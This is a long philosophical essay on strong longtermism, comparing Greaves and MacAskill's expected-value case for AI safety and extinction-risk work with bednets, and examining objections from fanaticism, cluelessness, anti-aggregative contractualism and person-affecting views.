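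Greaves and MacAskill take insecticide-treated bednets as the best near-term use of money. They cite a 2020 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They estimate what $100 would do for the far future under three assumptions about how many people will live. Their main estimate is 10²⁴ people. The most cautious, 10¹⁴, corresponds to a million years on Earth with ten billion people per century, no settlement of space and no conscious computers.

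| Use of $100 | Lives if 10²⁴ are to come | Lives if 10¹⁸ are to come | Lives if 10¹⁴ are to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The main estimate is so high because unlikely but enormous futures account for most of the average. A 0.01 per cent chance that humans fill the Milky Way would alone contribute 10³² expected lives. On the cautious estimate, bednets do much better than asteroid detection and slightly better than pandemic preparation. Only work on AI safety still does better than bednets, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists for it. They start from surveys in which experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 to 10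 per cent, lower this to 0.1 per cent to be careful, and estimate that $1 billion would cut that risk by a hundredth.

Estimates like these can vary enormously, so anyone who wanted a particular answer would have plenty of room to choose assumptions that produce it. In their shorter piece with Thornley, also from 2021, Greaves and colleagues use the same cautious 10¹⁴ but calculate that a $20 billion asteroid deflection system would save lives at $400 each. That is 0.25 lives per $100, roughly nine thousand times the corresponding figure in the table. The projects differ, but most of the gap comes from the risk estimates. The shorter piece assumes that a deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk. The longer one puts the chance that a big enough asteroid hits in the next century at 1 in 150 million and the chance that it would then kill everybody at 1 per cent, and assumes that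 preparation would cut that danger by a twentieth.

The figures apply to the next $100 spent, not to all of the world's spending. When Greaves and MacAskill were writing, only one major foundation focused on AI risk, spending under $30 million a year on it. They call this neglect crucial to their case, and say they aren't sure whether strong longtermism would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney similarly hold that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and leave open whether a more expansive form is true. A finance minister would need the expansive form to justify closing clinics to pay for the far future.

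### From the best option to a duty

An option can be best without being obligatory. Greaves and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond for her football. Wading in might do more good than staying dry, but the passer-by does not have to do it. If the child is drowning, the passer-by must wade in, because the stakes are high and the only sacrifice is wet clothes. They think acting for the far future resembles the second case. In the longer paper, Greaves and MacAskill add that the duty holds only if no serious moral prohibition stands in the way, and they deny that their view would justify atrocities for the sake of later generations.

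Peter Singer introduced the pond example to argue that people in rich countries must help the distant poor. In his version, the passer-by has only clothes to lose. A donor choosing between bednets and extinction research must instead weigh a child who will almost certainly die without help against future people who may never exist. Greaves and MacAskill partly concede this in a footnote about the examples they use to defend their principle, such as voting and fighting in the Second World War. None of these examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people.

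### A million dollars, spent two ways

A calculation shows how the argument depends on its assumptions. A donor with $1 million could save 200 people with bednets at $5,000 a life, a little more than GiveWell's 2020 figure. Or she could pay for work that cuts the risk of human extinction this century by one in a billion.

Let every century that humanity survives contain 10 billion lives, and let the risk of extinction in each later century be r. If humanity gets through this century, its 10 billion lives count in full. Humanity also gets through the next century with probability 1 − r, through the one after that with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected number of lives, given that humanity survives this century, is therefore:

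10 billion × (1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …) = 10 billion ÷ r

The series in brackets adds up to 1 ÷ r, which is the average number of centuries that humanity would last. The donor raises the chance of getting all those lives by one in a billion, so her money is worth:

(1 ÷ 1,000,000,000) × (10,000,000,000 ÷ r) = 10 ÷ r lives

If r is 0.01 per cent, the gift is worth 100,000 lives, five hundred times as many as bednets would save. At 1 per cent it is worth 1,000 lives, at 5 per cent it is worth 200, the same as bednets, and at 20 per cent it is worth only 50.

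The reduction of one in a billion is an invented figure, and the break-even value of r depends on it. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI, $1 million reduces the risk by ten times as much, and the gift beats bednets unless r is above 50 per cent. On their pandemic estimate, $1 million reduces the risk by about 1.8 in a trillion, and the gift beats bednets only if r is below about 0.009 per cent.

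The formula also counts creating a life as equal to saving one. Only ten of the 10 ÷ r lives belong to people of this century. At a risk of 1 per cent, the total is 1,000 lives, and the other 990 are people who would otherwise never exist. Somebody who thinks that failing to create people wrongs nobody would count at most the ten, and would buy bednets whatever r is.

Another assumption is that population stays steady, and this affects which disasters are worth preventing. In a chapter they summarise in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden consider a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. If the population recovers, later generations lose little, and extinction is far worse even in proportion to the deaths. If it never recovers, a tenth of all future lives are lost too, so preventing the smaller disaster does as much for the future, per death averted, as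 preventing extinction. Alexandrie and Eden compare three models of population growth, and only one clearly predicts recovery after a pandemic. None predicts it after a shock that destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion. If they are right, a longtermist has strong reasons to prevent the ordinary disasters that also threaten people now.

### Thorstad's criticism of the arithmetic

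David Thorstad, a philosopher who also worked at the Global Priorities Institute and co-edited *Essays on Longtermism*, noticed that in models like this one, a larger r makes the gift worth less. Saving humanity from one danger achieves little if another will probably destroy it soon afterwards. This is awkward for longtermists, who often stress how dangerous the present is because a high risk seems to make reducing it more urgent.

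Thorstad's 2023 paper "High Risk, Low Reward" puts the point in terms of proportions. Suppose the risk is r in every century, and someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk. The absolute reduction is f × r, and multiplying it by 10 billion ÷ r cancels the r and gives f × 10 billion lives. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only 10 billion lives, as many as one century holds. That is far fewer than 10²⁴, so cutting the risk by a tiny fraction would no longer beat every other way of doing good.

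The usual reply is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period. Beckstead quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that the greatest danger falls within the next few hundred years and that wise choices could bring humanity safely through it. Suppose that the risk is 20 per cent in this century and in each of the next ten, then drops permanently to 0.01 per cent. Under the formula, the donor's gift is then worth about 10,800 lives, far more than it would save through bednets. But if the danger lasts for thirty more centuries instead of ten, or if the risk falls only to 1 per cent, bednets do more good. Longtermists who think the present is very dangerous therefore need reasons to expect that the danger will end soon and that the world will then stay extremely safe.

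The better reply is that nobody knows what r is. Suppose the donor is 99 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 20 per cent forever, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will be 0.01 per cent in every later century. The expected value of her gift to extinction research is then 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 100,000, or about 1,050 lives. She should therefore choose extinction research over bednets, even though she is almost certain that bednets would do four times as much good. This reply restores the case for extinction research, but makes it depend entirely on a possibility she thinks very unlikely.

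### Can anyone predict effects so far away?

In *What we don't owe the future*, Ben Chugg asks readers to imagine somebody in the year 1000 trying to influence the present. That person would not have recognised our problems. Greaves and MacAskill raise much the same worry about would-be longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have ignored the benefits of science and tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence.

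James Lenman generalized the difficulty in a 2000 paper. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, not knowing that Hitler will be among her descendants. Even trivial actions affect who meets whom and which children are conceived, so people cannot know most of the consequences of almost anything they do. Lenman took this as a reason to doubt that morality can be mainly about producing the best consequences.

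Greaves answered in a 2016 paper that these hidden effects cancel out in everyday choices. Sparing someone is about as likely to lead to a future saint as to a future tyrant, so people can go by the effects they can foresee. But she also described harder cases, in which people have specific reasons to expect large effects in opposite directions and no good way to weigh them. Bednets may be an example, because saving children may change how fast a population grows, which may help or hurt later generations in ways that don't obviously balance.

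Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that in the harder kind of case, where evidence is this thin, several sets of probabilities may be equally reasonable. One option is then clearly better only if it is better under all of them. On that test, an impartial donor may be unable to say that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better than giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants the wishes of seriously ill children.

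Mogensen's result weakens the case for bednets as much as the case for extinction research, so cluelessness doesn't give the donor a reason to help people now instead. To justify that choice, she needs a reason to disregard effects she can't foresee. She might say that she is responsible only for what she can reasonably anticipate, or that a sick child has a claim on her that doesn't depend on the state of the world in a thousand years. Many people believe something like this, but neither reason comes from adding up consequences impartially.

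The best longtermist answer is that some projects require very little foresight. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball blown around a windy putting green. Its position is unpredictable while it is on the grass, but once it falls into a hole it stays there. Extinction is one such hole, and people can try to keep the ball out of it without knowing where the ball will roll next. Beckstead similarly argues that reducing existential risk is attractive because it works even if people know very little about the far future. This answer is strongest for asteroids, since nobody has much reason to think that looking for them will increase the danger.

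The answer is weaker for AI. Greaves and MacAskill say it would be overly pessimistic to suppose that safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. But in 2021 the shorter piece listed work at OpenAI as an example of efforts to give AI the right values. OpenAI has since become a leading developer of the powerful systems that worry longtermists, and people who share their concerns can reasonably disagree about whether supporting it made the world safer. In response to the complaint that their probabilities are arbitrary, Greaves and MacAskill describe the assumptions under which bednets would do more good than AI safety. The future would have to hold only 10¹⁴ people, the risk of catastrophe would have to be 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion would have to reduce that risk by only 0.001 per cent of its original level. They call this combination unreasonable, but they are less sure that no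 reasonable *range* of probabilities could include it, which is the question Mogensen raises.

Keeping humanity alive is also good only if the future is good on balance. MacAskill thinks it probably will be, since people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu accept this point about motives but doubt the conclusion, because they think harm is much easier to cause than benefit. Any driver in a crowded city could kill a dozen people in an afternoon, but hardly anyone could save a dozen in that time. People who only want to help themselves and their families may therefore do great harm to others as a side effect. If the average future life turned out not to be worth living, the 10 ÷ r lives in the formula would count against the donor's gift. Greaves and MacAskill reply that working on AI would still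 make sense, because it aims to improve a long future that will happen anyway. This defence again depends on the project whose effects are hardest to estimate.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Even if the donor's estimates are right, something about her choice is odd. Her million dollars would cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion. In all but one of a billion cases, her donation makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and in nearly all of those cases 200 people she could have saved die.

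Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it tells people to give up any certain benefit, however large, for even a tiny chance of a sufficiently better outcome. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but most people would think it at least permissible to save the thousand. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways the case for strong longtermism might fail.

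Rejecting fanaticism is difficult, as Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed with a chain of gambles. Suppose someone can trade the certainty of saving a thousand lives for a 99 per cent chance of saving a million. That looks like a good trade. So does the next one, which again multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the prize by a thousand. After about 2,060 such trades, the chance of saving anybody is below one in a billion. To avoid ending up there, a person must refuse some trade along the way, and must say that at that point no larger prize would make up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. Beckstead and Thomas show that this leads to extreme caution in some cases, and makes choices depend on distant events that the chooser can't affect.

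The chain shows that every available theory has a serious drawback, but it doesn't show that we should accept fanaticism. Beckstead admitted in his dissertation that he had no solution. He recommended that people keep using their inconsistent principles "tastefully" until somebody finds a better set. That is sensible advice, but it gives a donor little help in deciding whether a one-in-a-billion chance is too small to act on.

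Greaves and MacAskill's other reply is that the probabilities may not be small enough to make acting on them fanatical. People wear helmets and seatbelts to avoid risks of about one in a million, roughly the risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. On their estimate, a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety gets a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, and nobody would call that fanatical. The reply works less well for individuals. A $10,000 donation gives a chance of about one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that people make few, if any, everyday decisions based on such odds. A government can therefore answer the charge of fanaticism more easily than a private donor can. But a government also has sick and hungry citizens who can say that it owes them help, a claim that no particular person can make on a private donor like Shivani.

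## Can many small or future claims outweigh one person's urgent claim?

The calculations behind strong longtermism add up expected lives, so by those calculations it is better to let one child die whenever the money would save more than one life elsewhere. Philosophers have long used trolley cases to test such trade-offs. In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between a track where it will kill five workmen and a track where it will kill one. Nearly everyone thinks he should steer towards the one man, but hardly anyone thinks a judge should have an innocent man executed to calm rioters who would otherwise kill several people.

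The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson compared two cases in a 1985 paper. In the first, a bystander can save five people by pulling a switch that sends a trolley down a side track, where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people would pull the switch and most would refuse to push, although the numbers are the same. People therefore accept some ways of sacrificing one person to save five and reject others. By 2008 Thomson had decided that the bystander may not pull the switch either, because he has no right to force a sacrifice on a stranger that he would not make himself.

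Foot's explanation was that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. The tram driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few as possible, but the judge must choose between killing one man and failing to save several, so he should not kill. Foot thought the larger number should come first when the choice is only about whom to help. If one patient needs a hospital's whole supply of a drug to survive, and five others each need a fifth of it, the doctor should treat the five.

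A donor who pays for asteroid detection instead of bednets is in the doctor's position. She lets a child die whom she could have saved, but she doesn't push anyone off a bridge. Critics who describe longtermists as willing to sacrifice people are therefore using the wrong case, at least for gifts. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) notes that the duty Greaves and MacAskill claim doesn't extend to violating serious prohibitions and might cover little more than charitable giving. Wilkinson sees no clash there with common non-utilitarian principles. But the switch case doesn't help longtermists much either. The five people on the track are certain to die and each stands to lose as much as the one, whereas most of the people the donor hopes to help face only a tiny risk.

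Government decisions are harder to classify as harming or failing to help. A minister who never opens a clinic fails to help the people it would have treated, but one who closes a clinic while people are halfway through treatment may be harming them, particularly if they gave up other care because they relied on it. Philosophers disagree about whether withdrawing one's own help counts as harm, so the trolley cases may restrict ministers more than donors.

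### Do the numbers count?

John Taurek rejected even Foot's verdict that the doctor should give the drug to the five. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), he said he would toss a coin, which gives all six patients an even chance. He argued that each of the five would lose his own life but nobody would lose five lives, so the doctor has no larger loss to prevent. Few philosophers have agreed, since his argument would also require tossing a coin to decide between saving one person and saving a million.

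T. M. Scanlon kept part of Taurek's idea in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. According to his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. People may object only on their own behalf, and Scanlon compares their objections one at a time, so many small objections never add up to a large one. In his example, Jones is trapped under fallen equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must do it however many people are watching, because no viewer's disappointment comes close to Jones's pain. When the claims on both sides are equally strong, he does favor the side with more people.

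Emma Curran, a philosopher at Oxford, gives two common reasons for refusing to add up claims. In *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), she imagines a bystander who can stop a train before it runs over an unconscious man, but only by making all the passengers late. Nobody on the train will experience the sum of the delays, so there is no single large loss to set against the man's death. Weighing the delays against his life also seems disrespectful to him. In *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, Chappell (2025) uses the first reason to argue for adding up claims. Chappell argues that five people dying under torture is five times as bad as one, and that only those who count it that way fully recognise that each victim matters independently. That is a good answer to Taurek but a less effective one to Scanlon, who can agree that every viewer matters and still deny that their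 annoyance belongs on the same scale as Jones's pain.

Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that some number of headaches would outweigh a life. One way to reach that conclusion is by small steps. One death seems less bad than some larger number of people becoming paralysed, which seems less bad than many more people losing a leg, and so on down to headaches. Anyone who accepts every step must accept the conclusion, unless "less bad than" fails to carry over from one step to the next. Norcross also pointed out that people accept higher speed limits for convenience, although they know more drivers will die. A contractualist can answer that every driver gains from quicker journeys and runs only a small risk. But that answer requires judging the drivers' claims before anyone knows who will crash.

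Many people agree with Scanlon about Jones but would still let enough serious injuries outweigh one death. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims that allows both. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker adds up the relevant claims, giving stronger ones more weight, and favours the side with the larger total. Enough people facing life confined to bed can therefore outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people facing a very minor harm can. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, argues that a claim is relevant if others could sympathise with the person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Most people can sympathise with someone who would rather keep the use of her body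 than save a stranger, but not with someone who would let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate*, extending an argument from Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation*, presents a dilemma for all such rules. Suppose a doctor can save one person's leg or a hundred people's fingers, and that fingers are relevant to a leg but not to a life. On Voorhoeve's rule, the fingers may outweigh the leg. Now add one dying patient to each group, so that the doctor will save a life either way. The fingers no longer count, because someone in the other group faces death, but the leg still counts. Under the rule, the doctor should now save the group with the leg, although both groups have gained the same thing.

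The obvious repair, letting the two lives cancel out so that the fingers are weighed only against the leg, can create another problem. Suppose the doctor should save fifty people's legs rather than one life, and one life rather than a million people's fingers. If we combine the two winning groups and combine the two losing groups, the doctor must choose between a life plus fifty legs and a life plus a million fingers. Once the lives cancel out, the million fingers may outweigh the fifty legs, so that the combined losers beat the combined winners. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, sets out both problems and denies that they are fatal.

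Refusing to add up minor harms also causes problems when choices are repeated. *Sequential Dominance and the Anti-Aggregation Principle* describes cases in which this refusal leaves everyone worse off. Suppose a million people face a million decisions, each between saving a different person's hand and sparing everyone else a headache. If the hand always comes first, everybody keeps their hand and has 999,999 headaches. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies to a related argument of Horton's by rejecting the principles about choice over time that it relies on. The objections are serious, but adding up all claims would mean leaving Jones under the equipment once enough people are watching.

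### A child now or ten billion people later

Risk complicates the question further. Suppose a hospital can either save a child who will otherwise die this week, or spare ten billion future people a one-in-a-billion increase in their risk of dying early. If it saves the child, about ten of those future people will die early as a result. Someone who goes by expected value will therefore choose to protect the future people.

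If we compare claims one at a time, the answer depends on when we compare them. We could judge by each person's risk beforehand, which philosophers call the ex ante view. The child stands to lose her life, while each future person faces a one-in-a-billion risk of death. By the comparison Greaves and MacAskill use, that is the risk of cycling about sixty yards. Nobody could reasonably ask that a child die to spare him that risk, so the child comes first. She would still come first if there were ten trillion future people and ten thousand expected deaths.

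Alternatively, she could judge by who ends up dying, which is the ex post view. If the ten billion risks are independent, the chance that everyone escapes is only about one in 22,000. So if the hospital saves the child, it can be practically certain that some people will die, though it can't tell which ones. Each of them will lose as much as the child would, and there will probably be around ten of them, so on this view the many have priority.

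Voorhoeve's rule would help the future people under the ex ante view only if their tiny risks were relevant to the child's death. Curran argues that they aren't. In her example, Harry is the only person around when he sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. He would be wrong to let the very small chance of being hit by a car stop him from crossing. Curran concludes that no number of tiny risks of death can outweigh one near-certain death, just as no number of headaches can outweigh a death. But if ten billion people each took a one-in-a-billion risk to save the same child, about ten of them would die, even though each would have been wrong to refuse.

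### Does a known victim have a stronger claim?

Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). Heikkinen (2022) gives a simplified version of his main argument in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*. A million children will die unless they all receive the same one of two vaccines. The first fails in 10,000 children, and nobody can tell in advance which. The second kills 10,000 children with a known gene and protects everyone else. Both lead to the same number of deaths, so anyone who judges by who dies has no reason to prefer the first. Frick can explain why the first seems clearly better. It gives every child a 1 per cent risk of death, while under the second some children face certain death and can object.

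Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, gives another example that favours the ex ante view. Exactly one person in a million will die of a disease that a pill would prevent, but the pill would make everybody sick for a while. Each person would rather run the risk than take the pill. An official who judges by who dies would still give it to all of them, because on her view one death outweighs any amount of nausea. She would be overruling a million people for the sake of an interest that each has already weighed. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses a wider conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He finds that the ex ante view fits many people's intuitions in such cases, but that it may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

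The economist Thomas Schelling drew the contrast between identified and statistical lives in 1968. The Rokia experiments tested whether people favour identified victims, while the moral question here is whether they should.

Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, adapts a case from the philosopher Norman Daniels. Bernard will die without five doses of a medicine. The same doses would vaccinate five other people, exactly one of whom will otherwise die. If a doctor compares each person's risk, Bernard's near-certain death outweighs each of the others' one-in-five chance of dying. But one person dies whichever option she chooses, and the unknown patient is as real as Bernard. Those who favour Bernard can answer that a doctor has to justify her choice to each person as things now stand, and that none of the five faces a loss as likely as his.

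This reasoning, applied strictly, would also rule out much of what effective altruists do for people alive today. If a net costs about $5 and saving a life with nets costs about $5,000, each net has roughly a one in a thousand chance of preventing a death. A donor who judged only by individual risk would pay for a million-dollar operation on one named child instead of 200,000 nets that would save about 200 children. Few people who criticise longtermism on behalf of children at risk of malaria would want that. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* argues from contractualism to supporting the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets. On the ex ante view, that argument works only if nobody with a stronger claim needs the same money.

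According to Heikkinen, Frick treats the strongest individual claim as only part of what makes an act right, since otherwise a government would have to let any number of unknown people die to save one known person. The number of people affected therefore still matters. When Heikkinen applies Frick's view to longtermism, the conclusion depends on assuming that the long-term project does more good than helping people now, but not overwhelmingly more. Longtermists who expect 10²⁴ people to live will deny that assumption. Whether Frick's view supports helping the child therefore depends on the same uncertain estimates as the case for strong longtermism.

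If a hospital always favours known patients over larger numbers of unknown ones, everyone it serves is more likely to die, so they would all have reason to vote against the policy before anyone fell ill. This argument is strong within one society but weaker across centuries, because a child who is ill today was never going to live in the year 3000 and could not have gained from a policy that favoured people living then.

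### When everyone shares the same risk

Curran argues that, for extinction, the ex post view doesn't let longtermists keep most of contractualism and still put the future first, because the risks to different people aren't independent. An asteroid either hits or misses. If the ten billion people in the hospital's choice instead faced a single one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all, the expected number of deaths would still be ten, but there would be no possible outcome in which ten people died, and almost certainly nobody would die.

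Her own example is a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or for research into AI security. A hundred million people face a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and the research would halve it, saving fifty lives in expectation. But Arthur can't tell the ten patients that others will die if he treats them, since he is almost sure that nobody will. Curran compares the hundred million possible deaths with the patients' claims one by one, discounting each possible death in proportion to how unlikely the research is to prevent it. This leaves each with one two-millionth of its strength. She thinks claims that weak are not relevant to near-certain death, so the patients come first on Voorhoeve's rule as well.

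The hospital's choice then comes out as follows.

| How the hospital judges claims | Ten billion independent risks | One shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up all expected losses | Future people | Future people |
| Compares each person's risk beforehand | Child | Child |
| Compares those who may die, one by one | Future people | Child |

Curran reaches this result while granting that future people have the same kind of claim as people alive now. She thinks their claims are weak because donors can do so little to change their prospects, however large the original danger. Her objection would not apply to a far-future project that was likely to work, such as leaving money in trust. It also might not apply to a project for people whose lives would otherwise be terrible, if the worst off deserve extra weight.

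Kacper Kowalczyk suggested to Curran that Arthur could first decide which claims are relevant and only then reduce them for improbability. Each possible death would then be treated as a death when deciding relevance, and a hundred million of them would count as fifty deaths after the reduction. Curran replies that this order would make ordinary life impossible. An airline could never fly over a remote island with one inhabitant, because his possible death would make the passengers' convenience irrelevant, however unlikely a crash was. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the broader dilemma. If people may object on the basis of actual outcomes, most public policy becomes hard to justify, because it creates some risk. If they may object only on the basis of expected outcomes, it is unclear how contractualism differs from adding up costs and benefits.

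A harder objection is that Curran's reasoning seems to rule out sensible precautions. In her chapter on future people's complaints, she imagines a volcano that has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing a city of ten million. The government can either protect the city or pay for one dying man's treatment. The expected death toll from the volcano is 5,000, and most people would think the government should protect the city. But because the risk is shared, Curran's argument seems to imply that it should treat the man.

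Her first answer is that governments run whole programmes of protection against floods, earthquakes and eruptions, and a large enough programme will almost certainly save lives at some point, even if no single project is likely to. She admits that strict contractualism would still put preventing one certain death ahead of a programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives, and that a useless project could be justified by adding it to a good programme. Her second answer is that the odds are low for different reasons. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives when an earthquake comes, and over a long enough period one probably will, whereas efforts to steer the far future have low odds because nobody knows how to do it reliably.

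The second answer seems to support asteroid defence after all. If astronomers found a dangerous object early enough, engineers might well be able to deflect it. The odds of saving anyone are low mainly because large asteroids are rare, though one is likely to come over millions of years. Curran accepts that the ex post view can favour some long-term projects, and her argument is aimed mainly at those that offer tiny chances of enormous good. AI safety, on which Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate depends, fits that description better than asteroid defence does. Curran doesn't treat her argument as a refutation. She finds it plausible that a moral theory should support saving the man on the railway line and also permit people to guard against catastrophe, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

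### High stakes made of small benefits

Heikkinen shows that longtermism can conflict with Scanlon's and Voorhoeve's views even when the outcomes are certain. In one case, Lisa has to spend a million dollars on medical care. She can save one person's life, or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over several centuries. Adding up the benefits favours the foundation, but Scanlon and Voorhoeve would both save the life. In a second case, which involves risk, Sarah can give a million dollars in cash to about a thousand very poor households, or donate it to an AI research institute that has a very small chance of greatly improving a vast number of future lives.

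Heikkinen thinks Greaves and MacAskill's argument goes wrong when it moves from what is best to what people must do, on the ground that high stakes override ordinary moral limits. That ground is plausible when somebody lies to a murderer to save ten people, because each of the ten has much more to lose than the murderer. It is less plausible when the stakes are high only because many people each lose a tiny amount. Sparing everyone in history a broken fingernail might add up to an enormous benefit, but most people would not let a man die for it.

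Heikkinen suggests that being brought into existence, if it benefits a person at all, is a smaller benefit than escaping extreme poverty. If so, preventing extinction may be similar to Lisa's foundation, since it would give moderate benefits to a great many people. But extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, and their claims would be as grave as the child's. To answer those claims, Heikkinen has to rely, as Curran does, on the small chance that any donation will make a difference.

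Greaves and MacAskill reply that refusing to add up claims is most plausible as a view about what people should do, and that this does not affect their claim about which option is best. Heikkinen answers that the best option could then be one that nobody is permitted to choose, so knowing that it was best would not help anyone decide. Greaves and MacAskill also give the example of voting, where people have a duty even though the benefit to any other person is tiny. This counts against ignoring small benefits altogether, but Voorhoeve ignores them only when they compete with something much more serious, and few people would say that someone should walk past a dying man in order to vote.

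Longtermists could try to accommodate these views by limiting their duty to cases where future people's claims are roughly as serious as those of people alive now. That might mean focusing on preventing futures full of intense suffering. Heikkinen doubts that many actual projects would qualify, and advises longtermists to argue that all claims should be added up. They would then need Horton's objections to succeed.

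### The paralysis argument

People who think that harming is worse than failing to help face a problem when they consider the distant future. Mogensen and MacAskill (2021), in *The paralysis argument*, start from the difficulty Lenman raised, that everyday actions have large, unforeseeable effects. Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, illustrate it with a drive to the cinema. The extra car slightly alters the traffic, which affects which children some couples conceive. Some of those children later cause fatal accidents, and others prevent them.

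Suppose that driving to see a film leads, over the centuries, to a hundred early deaths and prevents a hundred others. For a utilitarian, these cancel out, so the drive is permissible. But if causing a death counts twice as heavily as preventing one, the drive is on balance as bad as a hundred deaths, and seeing a film can't justify that. The same would be true of nearly everything else anyone does, so people should try to do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill regard this conclusion as absurd. They think the most promising way out is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to do good, with a focus on the long term.

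*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* offers a less drastic solution, which is to narrow what counts as causing something. A woman's marriage may cause her child's birth, but her old schoolteacher didn't cause it, even if she would never have met her husband without that teacher. People may blame an arms trader for a murder, but not everyone in the supply chains that made it possible. In the same way, the driver doesn't harm the victims of an accident that happens three generations later.

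Someone who judges claims by risk can also reply that, as far as the driver knows, the trip is as likely to save any particular person as to kill them, so nobody has grounds to object beforehand. The same test favoured the child over the ten billion, and it also explains why distance alone doesn't excuse people. A factory owner whose emissions will flood a coast in two centuries is as remote from the victims as the driver is, but can foresee that the flooding will make the people who live there worse off.

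## Do we owe more to people who already exist, or who are close to us?

Suppose a factory's emissions will flood a coast in two centuries. The owner seems to wrong the people who will live there, but it is hard to say that the owner's choice of plant leaves them worse off, because it also affects who is born. Workers move to one town instead of another, meet people there and have children with them. After two hundred years of such changes, probably none of the coast's residents would have been born if the owner had built a cleaner plant.

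Anyone who wants to reject strong longtermism without abandoning future people faces this question. The case for strong longtermism gives a possible person in the year 3000 the same moral weight as a child who is ill today. Critics can reject this equal weighting by giving priority to people who already exist, or to people who are close to them. These priorities protect different people. A child in Mali already exists but is not close to a donor in Ohio, so the second priority does little for that child.

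### Does anyone lose by not being born?

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If everyone died tomorrow, about eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, but the trillions who might have followed would lose nothing because they would never exist.

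That removes the astronomical numbers from the case for preventing extinction, but extinction would still kill the eight billion people alive now. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, $1 billion of AI safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 0.1 per cent to 0.099 per cent. If the catastrophe is extinction and we count only people alive now, that saves 80,000 lives in expectation, or one for every $12,500. Bednets are cheaper, at about $5,000 a life. But if the risk is 1 per cent, the bottom of the range that experts gave, the same proportional cut saves 800,000 present lives at $1,250 each. Someone who cares nothing about possible people could then prefer AI safety to bednets, if she trusts the estimates.

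The view also seems compatible with thinking it wrong to harm future people. Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who did most to shape this debate, imagined somebody leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. The child is worse off than she would have been without the glass, and it makes no difference that she was born long after it was left there. People who are unmoved by 10²⁴ possible lives can therefore still want nuclear waste buried safely.

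### The non-identity problem

But few choices with large effects on the distant future resemble the glass. Most change who is born, as the factory does. Parfit called this the non-identity problem and discussed it at length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Suppose the owner can build a dirty plant or a clean one, and the clean one costs people today a little more. With the dirty plant, a million people will live on the flooded coast in two hundred years, with lives that score 60 on a scale where anything above 0 is worth living. With the clean plant, a million different people will live there, on dry land, with lives that score 80. Ines, one of the flooded residents, is glad to be alive, and without the dirty plant she would never have existed. The same is true of her neighbours. The dirty plant benefits people today and makes nobody who ever lives worse off, so on a strict person-affecting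 view the owner does nothing wrong by building it.

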